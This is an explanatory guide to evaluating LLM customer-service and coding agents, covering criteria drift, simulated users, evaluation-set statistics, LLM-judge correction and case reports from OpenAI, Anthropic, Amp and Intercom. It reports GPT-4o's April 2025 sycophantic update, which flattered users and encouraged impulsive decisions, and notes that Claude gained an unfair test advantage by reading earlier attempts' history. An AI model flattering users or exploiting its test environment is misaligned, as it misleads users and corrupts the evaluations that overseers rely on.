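The expert may change her mind about what counts as a failure while she is labelling. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this "criteria drift". In the study, nine practitioners who had built products or pipelines with language models thought aloud while using EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. EvalGen suggests criteria, writes checks for them and compares the checks with the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. The practitioners evaluated GPT-3.5-Turbo on finding up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets and describing each in one sentence.

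Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun, and later wanted to pass answers in which most of the items were proper nouns. One participant twice mentioned giving a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, just to be consistent with earlier grades. Another, who had started from suggested criteria, said the tool should force everyone to look at 20 examples first.

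The study was small, and each participant had only one session, so it can't show whether standards would settle after a few days. Shankar and colleagues suspect they wouldn't, because the participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them. Shankar also co-wrote the hamel.dev guide, so its advice on criteria drift isn't independent confirmation. Later studies by other researchers also suggest that people's criteria change. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had people rate ideas in two waves and used control ideas to measure how far their standards had shifted. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts made their criteria for a chatbot more descriptive as they reviewed its outputs.

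At the shop, the expert might at first fail every conversation where the agent asks a question before cancelling, because the question slows the customer down. After reading about several unwanted cancellations, she might decide the question is worth the delay. She then has to relabel the earlier examples, or the team will tune the judge to two different standards.

Changing a standard can also mean lowering it. The participants who relaxed their rule about proper nouns may have realised that it was too strict, or they may just have got used to the model's mistakes. This is a particular risk when a team compares models. Criteria based only on one model's traces may miss failures that only another model makes, so the expert should read some traces from every serious candidate before the final comparison.

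### Testing before there are any customers

A shop that hasn't launched its agent has no traces from customers, but it can write synthetic requests and run them through the full application. Simply asking a language model for test questions produces generic, repetitive ones. The hamel.dev guide recommends first choosing a few dimensions along which failures seem likely:

| Dimension | Possible values |
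|---|---|
| What the customer wants | Cancel, exchange, ask a question |
| Her orders | One recent order, two similar orders, an order that has shipped |
| How she writes | Clearly, vaguely, angrily |

These values give 27 combinations. Husain and Shankar advise writing the first 20 combinations by hand, because this makes the team think about what could go wrong. A language model can then suggest more and, in a separate step, turn each one into a message. The combination of an exchange, two similar orders and a vague writer might become "hi, the jacket doesn't fit, can you sort it out?" The expert reads the resulting traces the same way as real ones. Once the team identifies a failure mode, *Evals* suggests starting with one or two synthetic cases for it.

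Synthetic requests can't show how common a failure will be. They also tend to leave out the oddities of specialised documents, and can misrepresent dialects and groups of users that the model knows little about. These problems grow when a model plays the customer through a whole conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers.

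Simulated customers were easier to serve because they gave more details at once and rarely showed annoyance. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and hardly ever wrote a short message. When Zhou and colleagues instructed one model to behave more like the people in their study, some features improved, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

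The choice of simulator also affects the results. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the same agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then had people play the customer in 18 of the tasks, chosen so that the agent's average success rate with a simulated customer was 50%. With participants in the United States, the average was fairly close, at 45%, but results on individual tasks differed more. On tasks where the agent had failed all five times with the simulator, it succeeded with people 31% of the time. Part of that gap is expected, because some of those tasks will have had five failures partly through bad luck.

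Simulation would also distort the shop's table of failure modes. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people. People more often misunderstood the task or did only part of it. The success rate also varied between groups, from 51% for speakers of Standard American English to 39% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a single simulated customer would represent the shop's customers poorly. In both studies, the people were playing customers and had no orders of their own at stake, so real customers may behave differently from them too.

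Simulated customers are still useful for quick, broad comparisons. Zhou and colleagues suggest then testing with real people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Before launch, the shop could ask a few staff from other departments to try to cancel test orders. Once customers arrive, it could replace the synthetic cases with real ones.

### Comparing models, testing changes and catching regressions

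The evaluation set is a collection of cases that the team can run repeatedly. It often grows to 100 or more cases, and should cover every important kind of request and every confirmed failure. It also needs cases that call for the opposite behaviour, because an agent that never cancels anything would pass every test for unwanted cancellations. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes this problem with web search, where the company had to test both questions that Claude should look up and questions that it should answer from memory.

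To choose between models, the shop shortlists candidates from the public rankings and runs them all on the same cases in its own harness. Each run has to start from a fresh copy of the test database. In some of its tests, Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage by looking at the history of earlier attempts. The shop should also run each case several times, since a model may pass once and fail the next. An agent with a 75% chance of passing a case has only a 42% chance of passing it three times in a row. If engineers adapt the prompt to each model, they should tune it on one part of the set and compare the models on the rest.

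According to Anthropic, a team that already has an evaluation set can assess a new model in days, while a team without one may need weeks. In *Evals for AI Agents* (2026), an announcement of an online session, the company claims that most teams with agents on the market can't tell whether a new model improves their product.

The same set can test a change to the prompt. Suppose the old prompt passes 82 of 100 cases and the new one passes 88. The case-by-case results might show that the new prompt fixed nine failures and introduced three. If the application cancels the wrong order in all three, the shop may prefer the old prompt despite its lower total. With only 100 cases, some of the difference may be luck.

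Real conversations are especially useful for these tests because the team can replay all but the last turn and check what the agent does next, without having to simulate the customer. One disadvantage when comparing models is that every candidate has to continue from the old agent's replies. If the failure doesn't depend on the earlier conversation, a single message will reproduce it with less computation.

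The team runs the set before every release to catch regressions. Code checks cost little enough to run on every change. An expensive judge that hasn't found a failure for months can run less often, unless the failure it checks for would be very serious. Anthropic separates tests of what an agent can't yet do well, which should start with a low pass rate, from regression tests, which the agent should pass almost every time. Once the agent masters a difficult task, that task becomes a regression test. The shop wants a perfect score on failures it has already fixed, so the hamel.dev guide's warning that a 100% pass rate probably means the tests are too easy applies only to tests meant to guide improvement.

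### Where Anthropic's advice differs

The two guides agree on most of the method. Both recommend starting from real failures, checking outputs with code where possible, giving each LLM judge one thing to assess, and reading traces regularly. They differ on several practical points.

| Question | hamel.dev | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How much material to start with | About 100 traces to read | 20–50 simple tasks from real failures |
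| When to write a test | Usually after seeing the failure | Before the agent can do the task |
| What to check | The result first, then individual steps | Mainly the result |
| How to score partial success | Separate pass/fail checks | Partial credit |
| What a judge can answer | Pass or Fail | Also "Unknown" |

The starting numbers differ less than they seem to, because one counts traces to read and the other counts tasks to run. In the invented table, 100 traces produced 42 failures, which would be enough for a first set of the size Anthropic suggests.

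Husain and Shankar generally advise against writing tests before building a feature, because nobody can predict how a language model will fail. Anthropic recommends writing them first, because it often builds features in the hope that models will handle them well in a few months, and a test that current models mostly fail will show when they do. Most shops have less reason to plan so far ahead. But Husain and Shankar make an exception for explicit constraints, such as the shop's rule against confirming a cancellation too early, which it could have written on the first day. It would have been much harder to predict that customers who complain about a jacket's size would lose their orders.

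Anthropic found that tests requiring an exact sequence of tool calls are too rigid, because agents often find other valid ways to do a task. The shop can let its agent find an order by email address or order number, but it needs the agent to wait for the tool before confirming. Similarly, Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent requires a call that verifies the customer's identity. A reasonable rule for the shop is to test a step only if skipping it or changing its order could harm someone.

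An automatic check and a customer can disagree about whether a conversation succeeded. The benchmark that Zhou and colleagues used decides whether an agent succeeded by looking at the final state of the database. The people who played the customers judged 71% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the benchmark's tasks have known faults, and customers can also be wrong, so the shop's expert should read some of the conversations that passed as well as those that failed.

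Partial credit mostly changes how results are presented. Anthropic points out that an agent that identifies the customer and the problem but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails at once. Separate pass/fail checks record the same difference, and the team doesn't have to decide how many points each step is worth. The "Unknown" option is more useful. If a trace breaks off before the customer has explained what she wants, a judge that must choose between Pass and Fail can only guess, but one that can answer "Unknown" lets the team send the trace to the expert.

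## How far a small private evaluation set can be trusted

Suppose the shop runs two shortlisted models on 100 cases in its own harness, and model A passes 82 while model B passes 78. The cases reflect the shop's customers, tools and rules, so this comparison avoids the main objection to choosing by leaderboard. But Arena has about 43,000 votes per model, while the shop has 100 cases that a few colleagues picked and an LLM judge partly marked. A four-point lead on such a set needs as much scrutiny as a lead on Arena.

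### A four-point lead on 100 cases

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the examples in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. Another sample would have produced a different score, and the standard error measures how far such scores typically fall from the pass rate on the whole pool. For a pass rate p on n examples, the standard error is √(p(1 - p)/n), which is 3.8 percentage points for model A.

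Miller recommends comparing two models case by case, because they usually find many of the same cases easy or hard. Suppose both models pass 72 of the shop's cases and both fail 12. On the other 16 they differ, with A alone passing 10 and B alone passing 6. The standard error of A's lead is then

SE = √((10 + 6)/100 - (0.10 - 0.06)²) / √100 = 0.040

The 4-point lead has a standard error of 4 points, so its 95% interval runs from about -4 to 12 points. If the two models were equally good, the 16 cases where only one succeeded would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 6 about 45% of the time. Testing each model on a different set of 100 cases would have raised the standard error to 5.6 points.

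To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead L at the usual 5% significance level, the shop needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D - L²) / L²

cases, where D is the share of cases on which the models differ. The table assumes that D stays at 16%.

| True lead | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 3,130 |
| 4 points | 780 |
| 8 points | 190 |
| 10 points | 120 |

A set of 100 cases can detect a lead of about 11 points, but not the small differences that usually separate leading models. The same limit applies to comparing prompts. If a new prompt fixes nine failures and introduces three, the score rises six points, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time even if the two prompts were equally good.

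Running each case several times helps somewhat. In one of Miller's examples, taking ten answers instead of one to each of 198 questions lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Repeats average out random variation between runs, but they don't help if the shop happened to collect unusual cases.

Similar cases also add less information than independent ones. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, was three times as large once he accounted for the grouping. If the shop's 100 cases are 20 situations worded five ways each, and results within a situation correlate at 0.5, they give about as much information as 100/(1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 33 independent cases. The shop therefore learns more from adding a new situation than from rewording an old one.

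Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. The shop's expert can't mark that many conversations before every release, but the shop could reach this size for failures that ordinary code can detect.

### No failures in 100 cases

Suppose the chosen model never cancels the wrong order in 100 test cases. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of this result is (1 - f)^100, which is still 5% when f is 2.95%. More generally, after n cases without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence (the rule of three). At a 3% failure rate, a shop with 10,000 cancellations a month would cancel 300 wrong orders a month, which would cost $18,000 at $60 each.

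To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the shop would need 3,000 cases without a failure. It can get that many from live traffic. Code can check every conversation for a confirmation that came before the tool succeeded, and the shop can count the customers who ask it to reinstate an order. The rule of three also assumes that the cases are a random sample of customers' requests. A hundred easy requests handled without a failure would be weak evidence about how the application handles difficult ones.

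### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If an LLM judge marks the cases, the observed pass rate includes the judge's errors. Let TPR be the share of truly good outputs that the judge passes, and TNR the share of true failures that it fails. (The hamel.dev guide uses the same names the other way round, because it counts an error as the "positive" result.) The judge passes some outputs correctly and some wrongly, so

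observed rate = true rate × TPR + (1 - true rate) × (1 - TNR)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + TNR - 1) / (TPR + TNR - 1)

Suppose the judge passes 80% of conversations, with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.8. The true share of good conversations is then 0.6/0.7, or about 86%. Of every 100 conversations, about 86 are good. The judge passes about 77 of those and about 3 of the 14 bad ones.

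Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and shows how to calculate the uncertainty of the result. With 100 judged conversations, and 50 good and 50 bad examples to measure the judge's accuracy, the standard error of the 86% estimate is about 7.8 points. Even with an unlimited number of judged conversations, it would still be 5.3 points, because the shop knows the judge's error rates only roughly.

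If an expert marked 100 random conversations herself, the standard error would be only 3.5 points, so a judge of this quality is a poor way to measure one pass rate once. It saves work when the shop uses it on many versions, as long as its error rates stay about the same.

With very few labels, the correction can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often models recommended titles that weren't in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, it had only three labelled examples of such titles, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

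### A judge that is harder on one model

Comparing two models is riskier, because a judge may be more accurate on one model's outputs than on the other's. Suppose two agents each handle 85% of conversations correctly, and the judge passes 90% of those correct conversations for both agents (a TPR of 0.9). If the judge catches 80% of the first agent's failures but only 60% of the second's, perhaps because the second agent's mistakes sound more plausible, the observed pass rates are 79.5% and 82.5%, a three-point gap between two equally accurate agents.

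*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much more extreme case, using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was poor at marking both models' answers, but much worse with Gemma's. Its TPR + TNR - 1, which is zero for a judge that does no better than chance, was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma.

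| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | -12.7 points | -17.3 to -7.9 |
| Correction with one set of error rates for both models | -33.0 points | -49.3 to -19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | -0.2 points | -63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse because it divides by TPR + TNR - 1, which magnifies any mistake when that number is small. PPI++ starts from the expert's pass rate on a labelled sample of each model's outputs. It then adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rates on all outputs and on the labelled ones. That fraction is smaller when the judge is worse, so the estimate stays close to the expert's pass rate. PPI++ was the only method in the table to put Gemma ahead, though it still overstated the lead.

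The shop should therefore have its expert label some outputs from each finalist, without knowing which model wrote them or what the judge decided. Fiedler also recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model, and making a weaker claim when those rates are high or differ widely between models.

### How well judges agree with experts

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviewed 134 studies, of which 13 gave a comparable rate of agreement between LLM judges and experts. Agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. When most outputs are good, raw agreement can overstate how well a judge detects bad ones. If 6% of the shop's conversations contain an unwanted cancellation, a judge that always answers "Pass" agrees with the expert 94% of the time but detects none of those cancellations.

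Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the judge that always answers "Pass" would get 0. In ten of the healthcare studies, kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, and the study with the lowest kappa had 80% raw agreement. Agreement also depends on which experts the judge is compared with. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

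Whether such figures are good enough depends partly on how well experts agree with one another. Four studies from 2026 measured both:

- *InsightPro* (2026) had GPT-6 Astra and three experts score research ideas.
- *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared a judge with two experts on how well agents designed experiments.
- *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared judges with five experts on three features of models' work, including its validity.
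- Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PHMForge*, had Claude Sonnet 4.0 and two experts rate test scenarios for agents that maintain industrial equipment.

| Study | Items | Measure | Judge with experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *InsightPro* | 72 ideas | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| *Beyond Accuracy* | 60 traces | Correlation | 0.41 and 0.54 | 0.73 |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | Models' work | Kappa | 0.77 to 0.84 | 0.62 to 0.91 |
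| *PHMForge* | 30 scenarios | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.61 | 0.74 to 0.82 |

Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. The rows use different measures, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. In the first and third rows, the judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another. That standard is low for research ideas, where agreement among the experts was only 0.57. On agent traces, which are closest to the shop's material, the judge agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another, though the samples are too small to be sure of the difference.

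In the maintenance result, the LLM judge rated how realistic, difficult and correct the test scenarios were, not how well an agent had done. It rated the scenarios as more realistic and less difficult than the experts did. Patel and colleagues cite this as evidence that an LLM judge is a weaker rater than the experts it replaces. The result is a good reason not to let a model decide whether a test case is hard, but it is weaker evidence against letting one judge a cancellation.

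These figures can't replace the shop's own measurement. The expert can usefully start by marking 50 conversations again after a few weeks, without seeing her earlier answers. If her new marks match the old ones only 85% of the time, the shop should clarify the criterion before it blames the judge.

### What a set of past failures measures

A set that is mostly past failures gives the wrong overall pass rate. Suppose 60 of the shop's cases are known failures and 40 are random requests, and the agent now passes 70% of the first group and 97% of the second. The set's score is 81%, although customers get a correct result about 97% of the time. Reporting the two parts separately avoids this error, with the random requests used to estimate how often the agent works and the known failures used to check that old problems haven't returned.

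*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that if a model makes any errors at all, someone can build a test on which it scores zero. This matters when the shop compares its current model with a possible replacement on a test set built from the current model's failures. Suppose each model handles 90% of requests correctly and they share half of their failures. On a test of 50 requests that the current model failed, it scores 0% and the replacement scores about 50%, even though the two are equally accurate overall.

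Experiments have found the same bias. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed the examples that a chosen model found easy from four language-understanding datasets, and repeated this with 18 different models as the filter. On one dataset, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model had filtered it. Scores fell most for models built on the same base as the filtering model, and the ranking changed with the choice of filter. Human annotators had also disagreed more often on the remaining examples, so the comparison depended heavily on disputed answers.

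These were small models by today's standards, but the bias comes from how the examples were selected. The bias can also reverse, because once engineers have adjusted the prompt until the current model passes its old failures, the set favours that model. The shop can avoid both problems by running every candidate on the same fresh random requests and counting each candidate's failures. A second reader should check the disputed cases.

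### Tuning and age

Repeated tuning can raise an agent's score on an evaluation set without improving the agent. If engineers try 20 equally good prompts, and any two get different results on 16 of the 100 cases, the best will score about five points above the average by luck. Choosing that prompt and reporting its score is a small-scale version of what providers could do on Arena by testing many private variants.

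As with the judge's prompt, the remedy is to hold back some cases for a single final test. If the engineers rewrite the prompt after a disappointing result and test it on the same cases again, those cases have become part of the tuning set, and the shop needs new ones. A held-out set of 50 cases can reveal a large drop but not a small one.

Evaluation sets also go out of date. The shop may start selling gift cards, or a new model may fail in ways the old one never did. The hamel.dev guide recommends reading at least 100 fresh traces in each review, typically every two to four weeks, as well as after major changes and incidents. Between reviews, the team reads 10 to 20 a week, focusing on unusual ones. Fresh traces then replace cases that no longer represent the product.

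Scores from before and after such a refresh aren't comparable. The shop can connect them by also running the previous release on the new set. For longer periods, the guide suggests following product measures such as how many customers stay.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even a company with far more data than the shop can miss a failure that none of its tests measure. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

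OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and in A/B tests the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its release process did not include a test for sycophancy. It released the new version because it gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' vague objection.

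By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The tests did not measure sycophancy, so more test cases of the same kinds would not have helped. More users in the A/B tests would not have helped either, because users' approval is a misleading substitute for that measure when people often like agreement. Only the experts who read conversations gave any warning. Arena's votes would probably have had the same weakness as the A/B tests.

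OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, even when the measurements look good. The shop could likewise delay a release if its expert has a concern that she can't yet state as a criterion. During a live trial, it should measure what happened to the order as well as whether the customer approved. It can start with 5% of customers and read a random sample of their conversations before giving everyone the new version.

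### When the public ranking is better evidence

A very small private set can be a worse guide than a leaderboard. The table gives the chance that the better of two models scores higher on a random set of the shop's requests. It assumes perfect marking, models that differ on 16% of cases, and ties settled by a coin toss.

| Cases | True lead of 4 points | True lead of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 78% |
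| 20 | 67% | 87% |
| 100 | 84% | Over 99% |

If public scores correlate with the shop's results at 0.85, a model that is two standard deviations ahead on the leaderboard has a 99% chance of being better for the shop. Ten private cases can't provide that much certainty. A team with a handful of examples should therefore trust a large leaderboard gap. If the lower-ranked model does better on its ten cases, the team should collect more before acting on the result.

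The advantage shrinks quickly as the models get closer. Among four shortlisted models, the same ranking identifies the better of two about 64% of the time, and the shop could match that with 13 random cases if the true lead were four points. The public ranking is less reliable when the application has little in common with what the ranking measures. At a correlation of 0.32, even a model leading by two standard deviations would be the better one only 68% of the time. Twenty private cases would identify the better model about as often if its true lead were four points.

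A leaderboard is also the better guide if the team's only test cases are failures of its current model, or if nobody has checked the team's judge against an expert. The private result may then be biased, and adding more cases of the same kind would make the team more confident in it without reducing the bias.

Some failures matter even when the shop has few test cases. If the higher-ranked model reveals one customer's address to another in one of ten random tests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. The shop can't tell from this result which model is generally better, but even a 0.3% rate would be far too high to release the agent.

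## Surveys and case reports: how teams choose and test models

Many companies deploy agents without a task-specific evaluation set. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in production and six with agents in pilots. They also surveyed people who build agents and analysed the 86 responses, out of 306, that concerned systems in production or pilots.

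All survey questions were optional, and only 31 people answered the question about evaluation methods. Of those, 74% used human review, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used fixed rules. Pan and colleagues call human review the primary method, but respondents could choose more than one, so the 74% only shows how many used it. Even with a random sample of 31, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. This sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited people largely through Berkeley events and their own professional networks.

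Human experts check an agent's answers during development. They also review its work in production, where many agents only suggest an action and an expert approves it or carries it out. About half of the surveyed agents mainly serve a company's own employees, and 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. The shop could have staff approve every cancellation, but it would lose much of the saving that made the agent attractive.

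Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 had no benchmark set, which the researchers define as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on A/B tests, users' feedback and monitoring. One of the other five had experts write and label a set from scratch, and four assembled theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets. The teams described several obstacles:

- Regulated fields have little public data, and two teams needed months to collect and label their own.
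- One team gives each client different tools and local dialogue, so no single set would fit them all.
- Mistakes can take a long time to show. An insurance agent's errors appear later as financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment.

Seven teams said they relied on expert review while building task-specific tests, so at least two of the 15 teams without a benchmark were working on one.

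The interviewed teams typically tried the most powerful models they could get and kept whichever worked best in their application. Seventeen of the 20 used proprietary models, which cost little compared with the wages of the doctors or engineers they assisted. This is close to the weak claim for leaderboards, since teams picked candidates by general reputation and chose among them through their own trials. Replacing a model later was harder because prompts and tests had become so closely fitted to one model that a newer one could break the agent, and some teams kept old models running alongside new ones.

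### Surveys by companies that sell testing tools

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports a higher figure for testing, based on 1,340 responses collected in the two weeks from 18 November 2025. LangChain sells software for tracing and evaluating agents, so it benefits if evaluation seems normal. Its users are also probably overrepresented among the respondents.

| | Pan and colleagues | LangChain |
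|---|---|---|
| Has a test set | 25% of 20 interviewed teams | 52% |
| Uses human review | 74% of 31 respondents | 60% of those who evaluate |
| Uses LLM judges | 52% of 31 respondents | 53% of those who evaluate |

The difference in the first row may come from the definition, since a team can run offline tests without writing down expected outputs. The interview sample is also small, so its result of five teams out of 20 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 9% to 49%.

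LangChain also found that 89% of organisations had some way to observe what their agents do, while 52% ran offline tests. Many teams therefore already have the traces they need for error analysis. Among organisations with agents in production, 23% did no evaluation.

Usage records aren't distorted by people describing their own habits too favorably. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* draws on records from more than a thousand customers of its monitoring software. Over 70% used three or more models. Customers adopted new models quickly but kept the old ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 17% of customers in its first month, yet in March 2026 GPT-4o was still the most common model in the requests Datadog examined, almost two years after its release. Some customers may have kept it because they compared it with newer models and found it good enough, and others because they had no safe way to check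 a replacement.

None of these sources compares failure rates between teams that test and teams that don't. Pan and colleagues studied only agents that had reached users, so their sample excludes projects that failed before release for lack of testing. Their interviews show that a team can deploy an agent without a benchmark set, but they didn't measure how often such an agent makes mistakes, such as cancelling the wrong order.

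### How much effort testing deserves

Husain and Shankar's figure of 60–80% of development time includes work that most engineers would call debugging, and most of that time goes to reading traces and understanding failures. The hamel.dev guide also describes a much smaller way to start, in which one person who knows the users spends half an hour reading 20 to 50 outputs whenever the application changes significantly. Husain and Shankar sell a course on the subject, and clients who hire them to fix an AI product probably have more failures to study than the average team.

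Simon Willison, who doesn't sell the course, agreed with them in July 2025. In *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, he called robust evaluation the most important difference between well-engineered AI systems and careless ones. A year later he said he still didn't have a great feel for testing whether a change to a system prompt had improved a product.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the best-documented example of a successful product that began with little formal testing. In *Claude Code*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said the team tried several ways of finding relevant code, including an index of the whole codebase, and settled on letting the model run ordinary text searches. He said this beat everything else by a lot. Asked on which benchmark, he said there were some internal ones but the judgement was "mostly vibes".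 He also argued that better models eventually make much of the software built around them unnecessary, which is a reason to put effort into adopting them.

Other experienced builders also have doubts about evals. Aishwarya Naresh Reganti and Kiriti Badam have together shipped more than 50 AI products for businesses, and Steve (2026) found them noticeably less enthusiastic about evals than Husain and Shankar. Steve, who makes this comparison in the blog post *Eval Theatre*, had earlier called evaluation the biggest gap in most product managers' skills.

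The Claude Code team tested informally at first, then added tests for narrow matters such as concise answers and file edits, and later for harder ones such as needlessly complicated code. Anthropic writes that teams can get surprisingly far on manual testing, daily use and intuition, until the product grows and users complain that it feels worse after a change, and nobody can tell whether they are right.

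By July 2026 the Claude Code team was using both employee trials and evaluation sets. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu said that new features go to Anthropic's employees first and reach the public only if enough employees keep using them. Before a new model replaces an old one, the team runs its whole evaluation set on both. It is also building tests for habits that annoy people, such as finishing two parts of a five-part job and asking whether to continue. Wu said the team still doesn't have complete confidence that a prompt change is an improvement.

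Informal testing suited the early Claude Code for reasons that don't apply to many products. Its developers used it all day, so they saw its failures firsthand and knew what they had wanted it to do. Bad file edits are also usually easy to undo, because programmers can restore the previous version. The shop's engineers, however, don't buy jackets through their own agent, and a late or unsent order is harder to fix.

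Informal use can reveal a model that is much better, but a small gain is hard to distinguish from ordinary daily variation. This partly settles the dispute about switching. If a strong new model comes out and a trial takes an afternoon, the shop has little reason to wait for proof that its present model is at fault. Husain's advice to check this first still makes sense before a longer project, since no new model will add the missing tracking link.

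An informal trial can also miss a real gain, and so can a formal test that measures the wrong thing. Anthropic reports that Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo had tested models on writing code in a single attempt, but the new model's gains were on longer, more complex tasks. Qodo then built a new set of tests for agents.

### Amp's week with Gemini 3 Pro

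Amp is a coding agent whose makers choose the models for its users. Claude had been its main model since work began. When Gemini 3 Pro arrived in late 2025, staff sent more ecstatic messages about it in a few days than about any earlier model, according to Amp's *Gemini 3 Pro*, and the company made it the new main model. What had seemed like rough edges inside the company then became frustrating and expensive for users. Claude Opus 4.5 came out less than a week later, and Amp published this comparison:

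| | Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on Amp's own tests | 37.1% | 53.7% | 57.3% |
| Average cost of a thread | $2.75 | $2.04 | $2.05 |
| "Off-the-rails" cost | 8.4% | 17.8% | 2.4% |

A thread is one working conversation with the agent, and the last row is presumably the share of spending on work that went badly wrong. Suppose an engineer gave each model 20 tasks like those in Amp's tests. On average, Opus 4.5 would succeed on about four more tasks than Sonnet 4.5, which she might well notice, but on less than one more than Gemini 3 Pro. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro differed more in the cost of failures, where Gemini 3 Pro's figure was more than seven times as high. Neither the staff's enthusiasm nor the overall score was enough to predict that difference.

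Amp became more careful. Its *Try Claude Opus 4.5 With Us* says that a model may perform differently after release than during early access, and invites users to try Opus 4.5 for a limited time while Amp evaluates it. Amp has an interest in presenting each switch as an improvement, but its account of the Gemini episode is unflattering enough to be credible.

Amp's later switches brought smaller gains. Its *Opus 4.7* reports that the new model scored about 72% on Amp's tests, up from about 65% for Opus 4.6, or roughly one more success in every 14 tasks. The model also followed instructions more literally and filled in fewer gaps, so users had to describe their tasks more precisely. A shop customer who writes "the jacket doesn't fit" won't be that precise, and a model that scores better on precisely described tasks could serve her worse.

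By the time Amp published *Who Cares About the Model?*, it thought the differences between leading models were too small for one engineer to notice on one task. It still ran its benchmarks, because small differences add up over all its users. Ara Khan of the coding tool Cline, who tries every new model for a living, similarly told developers at an AI Engineer conference that they don't need to do the same.

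### Intercom's customer-service agent

Intercom's agent Fin answers customers' questions for other businesses, so it is the closest of these cases to the shop. In October 2024 the company moved Fin from OpenAI's models to Claude. According to co-founder Des Traynor, quoted in Fortune (2024), Intercom looked at millions of answers and picked the model with the highest resolution rate, the share of conversations in which Fin settles the customer's problem, rather than relying on any single example.

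When models resolve about 50% of conversations, a test with a million conversations per model can detect a difference of 0.2 percentage points in resolution rate. The shop could never run a test that large. Intercom reported an average resolution rate of 51% with Claude but didn't publish the other models' rates, so outsiders can't tell how much switching to Claude improved the rate. Fortune also gives an answer accuracy of 99.9%, yet nearly half the conversations stayed unresolved. A shop that measured only accuracy would miss those unresolved conversations.

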